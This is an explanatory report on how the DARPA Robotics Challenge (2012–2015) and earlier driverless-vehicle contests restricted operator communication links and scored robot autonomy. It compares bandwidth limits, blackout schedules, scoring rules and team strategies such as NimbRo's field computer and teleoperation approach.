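# How robotics competitions measured autonomy under degraded communication, and what they missed

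## What were these contests, and why did they weaken the operator's link?

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a competition for disaster-response robots that ran from 2012 to 2015. Its organizer, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), funds high-risk research for the United States Department of Defense. Teams from universities, companies and government laboratories entered robots that had to open doors, turn valves and use power tools. The operators, who commanded or supervised the robots from a distance, sat out of sight and worked over a communication link that DARPA deliberately degraded. Later contests took robots underground, where rock and distance broke the link, or limited the time operators could spend controlling them. These contests restricted the operators to test what the robots could do on their own. How well the results measure that ability depends on how each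 contest restricted the operators and scored the robots.

### From Fukushima to the Finals

On March 12, 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, workers entered the dark reactor buildings to vent accumulated hydrogen by hand. Their dosimeters soon reached the emergency exposure limit, and they turned back. The vents stayed closed, hydrogen built up in three reactor buildings, and explosions followed. Gill Pratt, the DARPA program manager who ran the Robotics Challenge, traced the program to this episode in *Robot to the rescue* (2013). He wrote that robots reached the plant from the United States and elsewhere, but weeks passed before the plant's staff had learned to operate them. By then the machines could do little more than survey the damage and take radiation readings.

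In a later talk, *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Pratt (2014) quoted a study of the accident's first 24 hours that found points where "minor differences" would have kept events under control. Nobody can know whether a robot would have made such a difference, but that possibility shaped the program's requirements. The robots had to be useful on the first day, work in buildings made for people, and be usable by people who were not roboticists.

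DARPA published its call for proposals in April 2012, with up to $34 million to award. DARPA (2012) listed the technologies it wanted to advance and gave three reasons for wanting supervised robots to do more on their own: non-experts could operate them, each operator would have less to do, and the robots could keep working over a poor link.

The first of the program's three stages, the Virtual Robotics Challenge of June 2013, took place in simulation. Teams wrote software for a standard simulated humanoid and guided it through driving, walking over rough ground and connecting a fire hose. More than 100 teams and individuals signed up, and seven software teams advanced to work with Atlas, a real humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. At the Trials, on December 20 and 21, 2013, in Homestead, Florida, 16 teams attempted eight separate tasks with physical robots. They had up to 30 minutes for each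 task, and the robots had power cables and safety lines to catch them if they fell. The Finals followed on June 5 and 6, 2015, in Pomona, California, where each of 23 teams had one hour to send a robot through a continuous course without cables or safety lines. Team KAIST of South Korea won the $2 million first prize.

The organizers described the Finals course in the opening chapter of the volume by Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma (2018), *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. It had eight tasks:

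1. Drive a utility vehicle down a lane and around barriers.
2. Get out of the vehicle.
3. Open a door and go through it.
4. Turn the wheel of an industrial valve through a full circle.
5. Cut a hole in a sheet of drywall with a power tool.
6. Perform a surprise task: throw an electrical switch on the first day, move a plug from one socket to another on the second.
7. Cross a strip of rubble, made up of either tilted blocks or loose debris.
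8. Climb a short flight of stairs.

Spenko and colleagues estimated that a healthy adult could finish the course in under ten minutes. The best robots needed most of the hour.

### Three ways to turn a valve

The valve in task 4 had a wheel about 26 centimeters across with four cross-braces. A robot can turn such a wheel with a lot of human help or very little.

In teleoperation, a person directs the robot's movements from a distance. To turn a wheel, the operator watches a camera picture, moves the robot's hand toward the wheel, stops when it touches the rim, closes the fingers and rotates the wrist. The operator then checks whether the wheel has moved or the hand has slipped, and takes a new grip. Each step requires the operator to look at the picture again and send another command.

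Under supervised autonomy, the robot plans and carries out parts of the task while a person sets goals, checks the results and corrects mistakes. For example, the operator might mark a valve in a three-dimensional scan and order the robot to close it. The robot's software then works out where to stand, how to reach the valve and how far to turn it. If the hand misses, the operator moves the mark and sends the order again.

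A fully autonomous robot would receive a goal, such as stopping a leak, before the run and no human input afterward. It would have to find the valve, work out that the valve needed turning, turn it, and notice and correct any slips.

In practice, supervised autonomy, or "task-level" autonomy, differs from teleoperation by degree, because a person can give large or small orders. DARPA's website nevertheless called the two opposites. For the Trials, Pratt had in mind orders as small as "take a step up the ladder", and he expected the operators to do most of the understanding of the scene. For the Finals, he hoped robots could follow orders like "clear out the debris in front of you". He compared the first level of skill to a one-year-old child's and the second to a two-year-old's. Even at the second level, people would choose which tasks to string together.

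The task requires both finding the valve and turning its wheel. If the operator has marked the valve, a person has found it and the robot has only had to work out the motion. A video of the robot's hand on the wheel captures only that motion, so a successful turn doesn't show that the robot can find a valve.

### What a poor link does to the operator

A link can suffer from low bandwidth, high latency or blackouts. Bandwidth is the number of bits the link can carry per second. A camera picture of one million bits takes a hundredth of a second to send at 100 million bits per second, but 100 seconds at 10,000 bits per second. Latency is the time a message takes to cross the link. Paul Perrone, whose company planned to enter the Robotics Challenge, gave Cacas (2012) an extreme example in *DARPA Lays Down New Robotics Gauntlet*: a simple change of direction can take the Mars rover Curiosity half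 an hour because messages to and from Earth take about 15 minutes each way. A blackout is a period in which the high-capacity link carries nothing. At the Finals, blackouts lasted up to 30 seconds.

DARPA reproduced these defects because a robot that works only over a perfect link would be of little use in a disaster like Fukushima. Pratt told Defense One (2015) that radio communication in a typical disaster is "just awful" because the infrastructure is damaged and the cell network overloads when everyone tries to call at once. At Fukushima, steel-reinforced concrete and radiation shielding made communication even worse.

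The other reason was to give teams an incentive to make their robots more autonomous. Teleoperation suffers most from a poor link, because the operator needs a new picture for nearly every movement. A link too slow for a stream of pictures can still carry short instructions. "Turn the valve clockwise" is 24 characters long, or 192 bits in ordinary text encoding, and crosses the slow link in the example above in about two hundredths of a second. A robot that can carry out such an instruction by itself keeps working while its operator sees nothing, whereas a robot that needs steering has to wait. Pratt described the teams' problem as giving each robot "just enough autonomy" to carry out small tasks without constant communication.

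The organizers of the Finals made the blackouts longest early in the run, so that robots with more autonomy could pull ahead. Later in the run, they shortened the blackouts and then stopped them, so that teams with simple teleoperation could also score.

However, a team can cope with a degraded link without making the robot much more capable. Its engineers can compress the images, rehearse the tasks, store ready-made movements, or have the operator wait until the connection improves. In their preface to the Finals volume, Spenko and colleagues concluded that teams had mostly "opted to adopt more conservative teleoperation strategies" and that the robots had shown only modest autonomy. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of autonomy and partly to the structure of the contest, in which the degradation was predictable, DARPA did not limit the number of operators, and the tasks were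 few enough to practice one by one.

### What DARPA wanted from people and robots

That verdict is only partly a criticism of DARPA, because DARPA never set out to remove the operator. Its 2012 call let each team decide how much autonomy its robot should have. Pratt wrote before the Trials that none of the robots would act autonomously. Pellerin (2015) reported for the Defense Department's news service, in *Human-robot Teams Compete June 5 at DARPA Finals*, that shortly before the Finals Pratt asked reporters to look beyond the robots and think about "people and machines working together as partners" over a very poor link. Pratt added that at least half of the computer science went into the human interface, the computers operators used to picture what was happening around the robot.

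A team could meet the stated aim of coping better with a bad link without making its robot more autonomous. For example, it could build a display that lets the operator understand a room from very little data. Better mobility or tool use could also help the team without adding autonomy. On its website, DARPA named four things a disaster robot needs: mobility and dexterity, skill with human tools, controls that people with little or no robotics training can use, and partial autonomy in deciding how to do a task. The Finals tested all of these together, so a robot could fail because of poor balance or grip even if it made good decisions.

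Some competitors described their work with more emphasis on autonomy. The team from MIT described the goal as a robot that performs useful tasks "with minimal guidance from remote human operators". This description still leaves a person in charge, and it does not define "minimal".

### The driving contests of 2004 to 2007

The rule about human control was much simpler in DARPA's earlier robot contests, the Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005, which were desert races for driverless vehicles. DARPA's report to Congress on the second race (DARPA, 2006) quoted the requirement as "fully autonomous behavior and operation at all times". Teams learned the exact route two hours before their start and could not steer their vehicles after it. In 2004, the best of 15 vehicles covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile route. In 2005, five vehicles completed a new 132-mile route.

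The Urban Challenge of November 2007 moved the contest to the streets of a former air force base, which the vehicles shared with 30 human-driven cars. For this event, DARPA defined an autonomous vehicle as one that drives with "no human driver and no remote control". Teams received their list of checkpoints five minutes before launch. Eleven vehicles started the final and six finished.

At these events, a crew with an emergency stop followed each vehicle, and DARPA staff could stop all the vehicles at once. When the Cornell and MIT vehicles bumped each other in 2007, officials separated them and let them continue. But nobody told a vehicle where to turn or when to brake, so the miles it covered were a fair measure of how well it drove itself, at least between stops.

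The Robotics Challenge gave up that simplicity, because completing a task depended on both the robot's skill and the operator's contribution. DARPA had some reason to allow operator input, since banning it gives useful results only when machines can already do a fair part of the task. The 2004 race had shown that there is little to compare when they can't. Robots at the level of a one-year-old would probably have scored close to nothing in 2013 under the same ban.

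### Forcing autonomy and measuring it

DARPA initially planned to use the communication link both to force autonomy, by creating conditions in which a robot that needs constant steering does badly, and to measure it, by recording how much communication each team used. In the 2012 call, DARPA said that if two systems performed equally well, the scoring would favor the one with the lower data rate. Under a draft of DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Rules* (2012), judges would rank teams first by how much of the tasks they completed, then by the total number of bits sent in both directions, and then by time. The stated rationale was that communication is scarce and that data volume is a "surrogate for 'autonomy'".

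By the Finals, the number of bits exchanged no longer counted toward the ranking, which was based on tasks completed and then on time, but the organizers still throttled the link. In their chapter of the Finals volume, they still argued that the fewer bits a robot and its operators exchange to do a given task in a given time, the more autonomy the robot has demonstrated. But the throttle limited what every team could send without showing how much any one team needed. Bit counts are also a rough guide to human effort, because an operator can study one picture for five minutes before sending a 24-character order, and a robot that needs no help may stream video that nobody watches.

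DARPA awarded one point for finishing the valve task at the Finals. A robot could earn it by turning the wheel by itself during a blackout, or its operator could wait half a minute for the next picture and then move the robot's hand a few centimeters, which took longer.

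## How did the DARPA Robotics Challenge restrict the link?

An operator's wait for a picture depended on the stage of the contest. In the virtual contest, DARPA limited how many bits a team could exchange with its robot. At the Trials, it slowed the link every other minute, and at the Finals, it stopped the detailed pictures for up to half a minute at a time.

In every stage, the restriction applied only to the link between the operators' computers and the computers that ran the robot's software. Software on the robot's side of the link could still use everything the cameras and laser scanners recorded.

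### A ration of bits in the virtual contest

In the virtual contest, each team's robot software ran in a data center beside the simulator, and the operators worked from their own institutions. Traffic between the operators and the software crossed a private network run by the Open Source Robotics Foundation, which built the simulator for DARPA. In the draft *Virtual Robotics Challenge Technical Guide* (2012), DARPA planned to vary the network's bandwidth between 32 and 1,000 kilobits per second (kbit/s), add latency, and drop all traffic for up to five seconds at a time.

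DARPA's press release on the results, quoted in Robohub's *DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge results* (2013), described the limits differently. DARPA imposed a round-trip latency of 500 milliseconds, so operators waited at least half a second to see the effect of a command. It also limited the total data for each run, with limits ranging from 60 to 900 megabits. Spread evenly over the 30-minute maximum in the draft rules, those totals average 33 to 500 kbit/s.

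The winning team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), reported the lowest limit as 64 bits per second in its final report, *Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response with a Humanoid Robot* (2017). That figure probably applied to commands going to the robot, since the team's pictures alone took 10 kbit/s in the other direction. Internet protocols add addresses and error checks to every message, and for one tiny message per second these additions would have been almost a hundred times as large as the content. After talks with the team, DARPA agreed to count only the content toward the limit.

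Team IHMC then shrank its messages as much as it could. It rounded off the target position of a hand or foot until the command fit into about 64 bits, so the operator could send roughly one per second. In the other direction, the robot sent a small image every second, which took 10 kbit/s. The laser data took another 10 to 20 kbit/s, because the software sent only the measurements that changed its map of the surroundings. The total just fit within the tightest limit, so the operators could receive a new image every second for a full half hour.

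The team had also written software that let the robot drive the vehicle autonomously, but it ran out of time to integrate the software and had trouble with the simulated physics, so its operators steered with a keyboard's arrow keys. Driving was the team's weakest task, at 13 of 20 points, mostly because of problems before the vehicle started moving. The team still won the contest with 52 of 60 points. The operators did all the planning, while the robot kept its own balance, which a person cannot do for it with a half-second delay.

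Leaving bits unused probably did not affect the top of the ranking. DARPA's draft rules used the bit count only to break ties, and the top nine teams all had different scores (52, 39, 34, 30, 29, 27, 25, 24 and 23). The bit limit encouraged teams to send smaller messages, and good compression achieved that as well as autonomy did.

### Alternating minutes at the Trials

For the physical robots at the Trials, DARPA switched the link between two settings every minute. *An Architecture for Online Affordance-based Perception and Whole-body Planning*, the account of MIT's entry by Fallon, Kuindersma and colleagues, gives the better setting as 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) with a one-way delay of 50 milliseconds, and the worse as 0.1 Mbit/s with a one-way delay of 500 milliseconds. IHMC's report gives the delays as 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, which agrees with MIT's figures if IHMC counted the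 round trip. On average, the link carried 0.55 Mbit/s.

The head cameras of MIT's Atlas robot produced up to 100 megabytes per second, 800 times what the link could carry in a good minute. The operators therefore requested single compressed pictures when they needed them. A rough view from the head camera was 4,900 bytes and a sharper one was 16,200 bytes, or about 130,000 bits. The sharper picture took 0.13 seconds to send in a good minute and 1.3 seconds in a bad one. The link also delayed the request and the picture by half a second each, so an operator in a bad minute saw the picture a little over two seconds after asking for it.

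A two-second delay is too long for an operator trying to guide a robot's hand as it moves, but tolerable for one who moves the hand a few centimeters, stops, and looks again. The bad minutes slowed this kind of teleoperation without preventing it, and operators never had to wait more than 60 seconds for the next good minute.

MIT's team relied less on the link by planning whole movements at the operators' end. The operator roughly marked an object in the sensor data, and software fitted a model of the object to that data. The operator then used planning software to prepare a complete movement and sent it to the robot, which carried it out alone. A half-second delay before such a movement hardly matters. The Trials settings therefore rewarded robots that could execute a plan for several seconds without correction. Teams had much less reason to build robots that could plan for themselves, because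 an operator had time to plan between pictures.

The network emulator that DARPA used to impose the limits also affected the results. Made by InterWorking Labs (IWL), it was a computer that sat in the middle of a connection and imitated a worse one. When a team sent data faster than the limit allowed, the emulator at the Trials stored up to ten seconds' worth of the excess instead of discarding it, so new pictures could be stuck behind ten seconds of old ones. MIT's software avoided this queue by measuring the delay of each message, using that to infer which setting was in force, and sending no more than that setting allowed.

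This worked until contest staff accidentally swapped the delays, pairing the short delay with the low capacity. MIT's software took the short delay to mean high capacity and sent too much data. Data then reached the operators ten seconds late until they manually reduced their requests. Fallon and colleagues concluded that small buffers would be better, since engineers can choose a network's buffers, while latency and packet loss occur naturally.

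### Bursts and blackouts at the Finals

At the Finals, DARPA split the connection into a slow link and a fast one. The slow link was always on, ran in both directions and carried 9,600 bits per second, about a tenth of the rate at the Trials' worst setting. The fast link carried about 300 Mbit/s, but only from the robot to the operators, so every command had to use the slow link even while pictures were arriving on the fast one. The organizers' chapter in the volume by Spenko and colleagues and the emulator maker's own account, IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, both give this capacity and direction for the fast link.

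The restriction depended on where the robot was. DARPA treated driving, leaving the vehicle, opening the door and climbing the stairs as outdoor tasks, and kept the fast link open for them with a latency of about 10 milliseconds. Teams could therefore earn half of the eight points while their operators had live video. Once the robot was through the door, DARPA treated it as being inside a building, although the whole course was in the open air. The emulator simulated the effect of walls during the valve, drywall, surprise and rubble tasks by opening the fast link for one second at a time, with blackouts of 1 to 30 seconds in between.

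Blackout lengths varied slightly around an average that fell linearly during the run, and the blackouts stopped after about 45 minutes. DARPA changed the schedule each day and, according to IWL, kept it secret, so operators could not know when the next burst would come. But they knew the general pattern, so the Finals volume's editors could still call the degradation predictable. IWL saw that teams had tailored their network software to that pattern.

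The length of the blackouts depended on the time since the start of the run, regardless of how long the robot had been indoors. A robot that drove quickly and got through the door early would therefore face longer blackouts at the valve than one that arrived late, which complicates comparisons between teams. For example, if the average blackout lasted 30 seconds at the start and shortened steadily to zero at 45 minutes, it would last 20 seconds at 15 minutes and 10 seconds at 30 minutes.

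Under the same assumption, a robot that spent the whole period indoors would receive about 35 bursts in the first 15 minutes, 58 in the second 15 and 216 in the third. Turning the valve after 12 minutes is therefore better evidence of autonomy than turning it after 40, but both earned one point. Team KAIST finished its winning run in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, so it did all its indoor work before the blackouts ended.

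### NimbRo's network

The entry of team NimbRo Rescue, from the University of Bonn, shows where the emulator sat and how engineers could work around it. Its robot, Momaro, had two arms and four legs ending in wheels, and it finished seven of the eight tasks in 34 minutes, which put it in fourth place. Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018) described its communication system in *NimbRo Rescue*. Data from the robot passed through the system in this order:

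robot → radio → field computer → emulator → operators' computers

The field computer was one or more optional machines beside the course. It stood in for the more powerful computers that DARPA expected future robots to carry. A team could use it for tasks such as processing camera images without adding weight to the robot. Because the field computer stood on the robot's side of the emulator, the blackouts never cut it off from the robot. DARPA also offered a connection to remote cloud computers at 50 Mbit/s in each direction, but no team used it, mainly for lack of development time.

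The radio link to the robot had plenty of capacity but sometimes lost data, while the connection through the emulator lost little data but had strictly limited capacity. NimbRo's engineers therefore used the field computer to collect data from the radio link and prepare it for the emulator.

For the slow link, the field computer packed the most urgent information into one packet per second:

| Content of the packet | Average size in bits |
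|---|---|
| Camera image, 160 by 120 pixels | 6,000 |
| Positions of the robot's joints | 736 |
| State of the robot's base | 472 |
| Outlines of the hand and nearby objects, from the laser scanner | 250 |
| Position and orientation of the robot | 136 |
| Loudness at the right hand | 8 |
| **Total** | **7,602** |

The operators could tell from the last item whether the drill was running. They could choose which of the robot's cameras supplied the image. The image was crude, but it let them make quick decisions without waiting for the next burst of data.

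Commands to the robot were smaller still. A command for the robot's arms took 96 bits, and the operators' station could send five per second, for a total of 480 bits per second, or 5% of the slow link. The operator wore a headset and held a tracked controller in each hand, and the robot's arms copied the operator's movements. NimbRo could therefore keep directing the arms by hand during a blackout. The slow link had ample room for detailed human control, but the operators lacked a good view.

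The operators got that view from the bursts. The field computer stored the latest version of every message from the robot, including pictures from seven cameras and a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. It sent them all toward the operators repeatedly, at a constant 200 Mbit/s. During a blackout, the emulator discarded the data. Because the stream was already running when the link opened, the operators had a good chance of receiving complete, recent messages.

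Teams had to repeat their data because the emulator at the Finals, unlike the one at the Trials, didn't save data for later. IWL reported that the emulator even deleted the packets waiting in its queue when a blackout began. A one-second window could also open in the middle of a message, so a team repeating a block of data without a pause could be sure of getting a whole copy through only if the block took half a second or less to send. Some teams stayed safely under that limit by fitting a full set of pictures and three-dimensional data into a third of a second. Others sent small test packets to detect the start of a burst, then used the slow link to tell the robot to begin sending. This worked only if the slow link was nearly empty, since the request had to reach the robot before the second was over.

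NimbRo's display combined the detailed three-dimensional scene from the last burst with the robot's position, which the slow link kept updating. During a blackout the operator could watch the robot's hand approach the valve, although the picture of the valve was many seconds old. This worked because the valve stayed in place. If a tool had fallen off a shelf, the display would have kept showing it in its old place until the next burst, and only the small camera image and the laser outlines could have revealed the mistake.

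### How much data, and how old?

The table compares all the settings using a compressed picture of 30 kilobytes, or 240,000 bits. It leaves out latency, and its figures for the virtual contest are based on the assumption that teams spread their data allowance evenly over 30 minutes.

| Link setting | Capacity toward the operators | Time to send the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual contest, largest ration | 500 kbit/s | 0.5 seconds |
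| Virtual contest, smallest ration | 33 kbit/s | 7 seconds |
| Trials, good minute | 1 Mbit/s | 0.24 seconds |
| Trials, bad minute | 100 kbit/s | 2.4 seconds |
| Finals, slow link | 9.6 kbit/s | 25 seconds |
| Finals, fast link when open | 300 Mbit/s | less than 0.001 seconds |

Sending the picture over the slow link at the Finals took almost as long as the longest blackout, so an operator who wanted a detailed view was usually better off waiting for the next burst.

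The Finals allowed by far the most data of any stage, although the 9,600 bits per second limit alone makes them look the harshest. Even with the longest blackouts, the fast link was open for one second in every 31, so it averaged 300 ÷ 31, or about 9.7 Mbit/s. That is nearly 18 times the Trials average of 0.55 Mbit/s. Four bursts at the Finals could carry 1,200 megabits, more than the 990 megabits the Trials link could carry over a full 30-minute task.

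The Finals restricted how up to date the operator's picture was. At the Trials, even during a minute when the link was degraded, the operator could have a 30-kilobyte picture about three seconds after the robot took it. At the Finals, the operator might receive a detailed scan of the whole room and then have to rely on it for half a minute. More compression couldn't shorten that wait, because the fast link carried nothing during a blackout. Compression did help on the slow link, where NimbRo used it to send one small image every second.

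This design rewarded robots that could act safely on their own for up to 30 seconds. If a robot noticed its hand slipping off the valve and took a new grip, its operator did not have to discover the slip at the next burst. A robot that could find the valve and start work unprompted saved the operator more work. But many useful movements, such as reaching for a wheel, take less than half a minute. An operator could plan one from a fresh scan, send the order over the slow link and inspect the result when the next burst arrived. The robot only had to carry out the movement, and the operator still decided what to do next.

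Operators also had time to wait for pictures. If an operator split each of the four indoor tasks into ten steps and waited for a new burst before every step, the waiting would add up to about 21 minutes of the one-hour run, even if every blackout lasted the full 30 seconds. The team would probably lose first prize, since time broke ties, but the robot could still finish. IHMC's robot completed all eight tasks and took second place. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a retrospective on the team's software, called the way it was controlled "scrupulous direct teleoperation".

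IWL, whose staff watched the network traffic during the Finals, reported that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and took this as a sign of greater autonomy. But IWL gave no figures for individual teams, and good compression would produce the same pattern. Measured data use also depends on where the traffic is measured. NimbRo's field computer kept sending 200 Mbit/s whether or not anything was getting through, so a meter in front of the emulator would have recorded very heavy use. Behind the emulator, the same team's traffic came to less than 8 kbit/s during a blackout, even though an operator could be directing the robot's arms the whole time.

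## How were partial success, recoveries and human help scored?

At every stage of the Robotics Challenge, DARPA ranked the teams first by how much of the tasks they completed, but it changed the tiebreaker. Under the draft rules of the virtual contest, a tie went to the team that had exchanged fewer bits with its robot. At the Trials, it went to the team whose robot had needed less physical help. At the 2015 Finals, it went to the faster team, and human help affected the ranking almost entirely through the time it took.

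### Up to four points per task at the Trials

TRACLabs, a Texas company that wrote software for one of the Atlas robots, set out the scoring in its final report, TRACLabs' *A Coordinated Control Architecture for Disaster Response Robots* (2016). At the Trials, each team had a single 30-minute attempt at each of the eight tasks. DARPA divided every task into three parts worth one point each:

| Task | One point | One point | One point |
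|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Drive the course | Get out | Walk out of the end zone |
| Terrain | Cross ramps and a first set of blocks | Go up and down flat steps | Go up and down slanted steps |
| Ladder | Reach the first step | Reach the fourth step | Reach the landing |
| Debris | Remove five pieces | Remove five more | Walk through the doorway |
| Doors | Pass a door that pushes open | Pass a door that pulls open | Pass a pull door with a spring |
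| Wall | Cut one side of a triangle | Cut a second side | Cut the third and punch out the piece |
| Valves | Turn a lever | Turn one wheel | Turn another wheel |
| Hose | Carry the nozzle across a line | Touch it to a pipe | Screw it on |

A robot that completed all three parts without a fall or help from its field crew earned a bonus point. Each task was worth up to four points, and the whole event was worth up to 32. If an Atlas fell and pulled on its safety rope, this counted as an intervention, so the team lost five minutes and the robot had to go back to a reset area.

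The scores under these rules were fairly detailed. A robot earned four points for finishing a task without physical help, and three if it finished but had fallen or needed help. TRACLabs earned four points on the valves. It earned two on the hose because its robot touched the nozzle to the pipe but couldn't screw it on.

The Japanese company SCHAFT won with 27 points, according to DARPA (2013). IHMC followed with 20, Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue with 18 and MIT with 16. Pratt had said he would be thrilled if even one team scored half the points, and four did. TRACLabs and Worcester Polytechnic Institute tied at 11 points, and TRACLabs took sixth place because it had fewer interventions.

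Partial credit also let teams collect points without much of the skill that DARPA wanted to test. In the debris task, TRACLabs drove its robot into the planks. The first pass removed five pieces in about a minute and ended in a fall, as the team had expected. The point it earned was worth the five-minute penalty that followed. In the earlier virtual contest, the team had earned all 20 points for walking by having the simulated robot cross a mud pit on its back and hop over rubble on all fours. TRACLabs described this as solving "the problem of scoring points, not the problem of controlling a live Atlas".

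### One point per task at the Finals

At the Finals, DARPA dropped the subtask points and the bonus. A robot had one hour for the course and earned one point for each task it completed. Each team made one run on each of two days, and the better run counted.

DARPA defined completion by things an official could see. Its task descriptions, reprinted by Crowe (2015) in *Watch 4 Robots Conquer a DARPA Finals Test Course*, required both rear wheels of the vehicle to cross the finish line and gave no point if the vehicle or robot had moved a barrier. On the stairs, every point of contact had to be on or above the top step. The robot completed its exit from the vehicle when every part of it that touched the ground was inside a marked zone, though TRACLabs noted that it did not have to be standing.

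DARPA relaxed its rule on physical help before the Finals. In June 2014, it announced that people would not be allowed to intervene if a robot fell or got stuck, but at the Finals a team could call for a reset, in which people picked the robot up and moved it to a restart point. New Atlas explained that a reset simulated sending in a second robot to replace the first. New Atlas and The Robot Report both gave the penalty as ten minutes. TRACLabs gave a figure of five minutes for teams that chose to have their robot removed from the vehicle instead of risking the climb down, so the two figures may describe different cases.

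The accounts also differ on where the robot restarted. New Atlas reported that it restarted at the beginning of the task it had failed. In DARPA's descriptions, a robot that needed a reset during any task after the drive, even on the stairs, went back to an area outside the door. If officials followed DARPA's descriptions, a late reset was a larger penalty than an early one, because the robot had to cross more of the course again.

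DARPA published these final standings, with times in minutes and seconds:

| Points | Teams and times |
|---|---|
| 8 | KAIST 44:28, IHMC 50:26, Tartan Rescue 55:15 |
| 7 | NimbRo Rescue 34:00, RoboSimian 47:59, MIT 50:25, WPI-CMU 56:06 |
| 6 | DRC-Hubo at UNLV 57:41 |
| 5 | TRACLabs 49:00, AIST-NEDO 52:30 |
| 4 | NEDO-JSK 58:39, SNU 59:33 |
| 3 | THOR 27:47, HRP2-Tokyo 30:06, Robotis 30:23, ViGIR 48:49 |
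| 2 | Walk-Man 36:35, Trooper 42:32 |
| 1 | Hector 2:44 |
| 0 | Valor, Aero, Grit, HKU |

Three teams completed all eight tasks, so time decided the order of the prizes. The official time apparently stopped at a team's last point, so later unsuccessful attempts did not add to it. TRACLabs scored its fifth point after about 49 minutes and kept going until its robot fell on the tilted blocks near the end of the hour, but its official time is 49:00.

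Counting only the better run also kept failures out of the standings. On the second day, TRACLabs' robot fell while getting out of the vehicle and ruptured two hydraulic lines, which ended the run, but the standings show only the team's first-day result.

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, is a review based on videos and the teams' own reports. It concludes that, among teams that attempted every task, only WPI-CMU and Tartan Rescue would have proven useful over both days if people could not have rescued the robots. The paper was written by members of WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon whose robot never fell. Tartan Rescue placed third and WPI-CMU seventh. WPI-CMU's operators had deliberately aimed for points and ignored speed, which left them last among the four teams that scored seven points.

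### Why whole-task points made partial autonomy harder to see

An outside observer needs to know how each step of a task turned out and who controlled it to see partial autonomy. The Trials scores gave some information about how steps turned out but none about who controlled them, and the Finals scores gave no information about either.

The hose task shows how the Trials and Finals rules differ. Suppose a robot finds the nozzle, carries it over and touches it to the pipe on its own, and the operator then takes over and fails to screw it on. Under the Trials rules, the team gets two points. It would also get two points if the operator had steered the robot to the pipe and the robot's own software had then failed at the last step. The score shows where the attempt failed but not who was in control, so a researcher with the team's logs knows which step to examine. Under the Finals rule, both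 attempts would score zero, the same as an attempt in which the robot never found the nozzle.

A team could also score zero on a task at the Finals for reasons unrelated to that task. TRACLabs skipped the drywall task to save time, although it had done fairly well at it in practice, and its robot never reached the stairs. It got no point for either, just as it got none for the rubble, where its robot fell partway across. At the Trials, time lost on one task did not reduce the time for another. The continuous course at the Finals was closer to a real mission, but it made a robot's score on the later tasks depend on how quickly it had done the earlier ones.

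The Finals scores also showed less about physical help. After most resets, a robot could try the task again and earn the same single point as a robot that nobody had touched. The reset appeared only as ten extra minutes in the total time, indistinguishable from ten minutes of slow walking. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (Pippine, Strauss et al., 2017), a review of DARPA's contests by organizers, warned that small rule changes can have unintended consequences. It did not name any, but the loss of this information may have been one.

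### Two runs with the same score

Two invented runs differ only on the rubble. Both robots reach the tilted blocks after 30 minutes with six points and need 20 steps to cross.

In run A, the operator chooses where the robot puts its foot for every step. The operator takes 15 seconds to study the picture and mark the spot, and the robot takes another 15 seconds to step, so 20 steps take 10 minutes.

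In run B, the operator marks the far side of the blocks as the target and sends one order. The robot's software then takes 15 seconds to choose each foothold, and the robot takes 15 seconds to make each step, so this crossing also takes 10 minutes. In both runs, the robot climbs the stairs in five more minutes and finishes the course.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the footholds | Operator | Robot |
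| Orders sent on the rubble | 20 | 1 |
| Operator's working time on the rubble | 5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Resets | 0 | 0 |
| Points | 8 | 8 |
| Official time | 45:00 | 45:00 |

The two teams would tie, although one robot chose 20 footholds and the other chose none. The blackouts would not break the tie, because by this stage of the run they would probably average 10 seconds or less. The operator in run A would usually receive a new picture while the robot was still taking the previous step.

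If both operators left their desks for four minutes during the crossing, the robot in run A would finish its current step and stand still, while the robot in run B would keep walking. The Finals included no such test.

Breaking ties by time could favor the robot that did less on its own. If the software in run B needed 20 seconds to choose each foothold instead of 15, the robot would finish 100 seconds later and rank below run A. In the real standings, NimbRo was almost 14 minutes faster than any other seven-point team, using a robot whose arms copied its operator's movements. Schwarz and colleagues wrote that the contest's requirements exceeded what autonomous robots could do at the time, so the team used teleoperation to bring human intelligence into the system.

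The finals of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a later contest, used much the same scoring for robots that were meant to be teleoperated. A person controlled a distant robot and was supposed to feel present where the robot was. Teams earned one point for each of ten tasks, the better of two days counted and time broke ties, according to *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023). Judges could add up to five points for the experience of using the system. NimbRo won with all 15 points in 5 minutes and 50 seconds. The task points suited this contest as well as they suited DARPA's because they did not depend on who controlled the robot.

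### What each kind of help cost

DARPA's rules put a price on operator input, on recovery without physical intervention, and on physical intervention:

| Event | Price at the Trials | Price at the Finals |
|---|---|---|
| Operator input | The time it took | The time it took |
| Recovery | The time it took, plus the bonus point if the robot had fallen | The time it took |
| Physical intervention | 5 minutes, the bonus point and a worse position in a tie | Reportedly 10 minutes, plus the time to repeat part of the course |

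At the Finals, a fall while getting out of the vehicle carried a heavier penalty. Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that the robot was reset and the team lost the point for that task. The reset area was outside the door, beyond the vehicle, so the robot could not try again to climb out.

A five-minute penalty in a 30-minute task and a ten-minute penalty in a one-hour run each took one-sixth of the available time. At the Finals, one more ten-minute penalty would have cost KAIST the win. It finished 5 minutes and 58 seconds ahead of IHMC, and the penalty would have put it at 54:28, in second place and 47 seconds ahead of Tartan Rescue. But an operator could send any number of commands without penalty, as long as the robot never had to wait for them.

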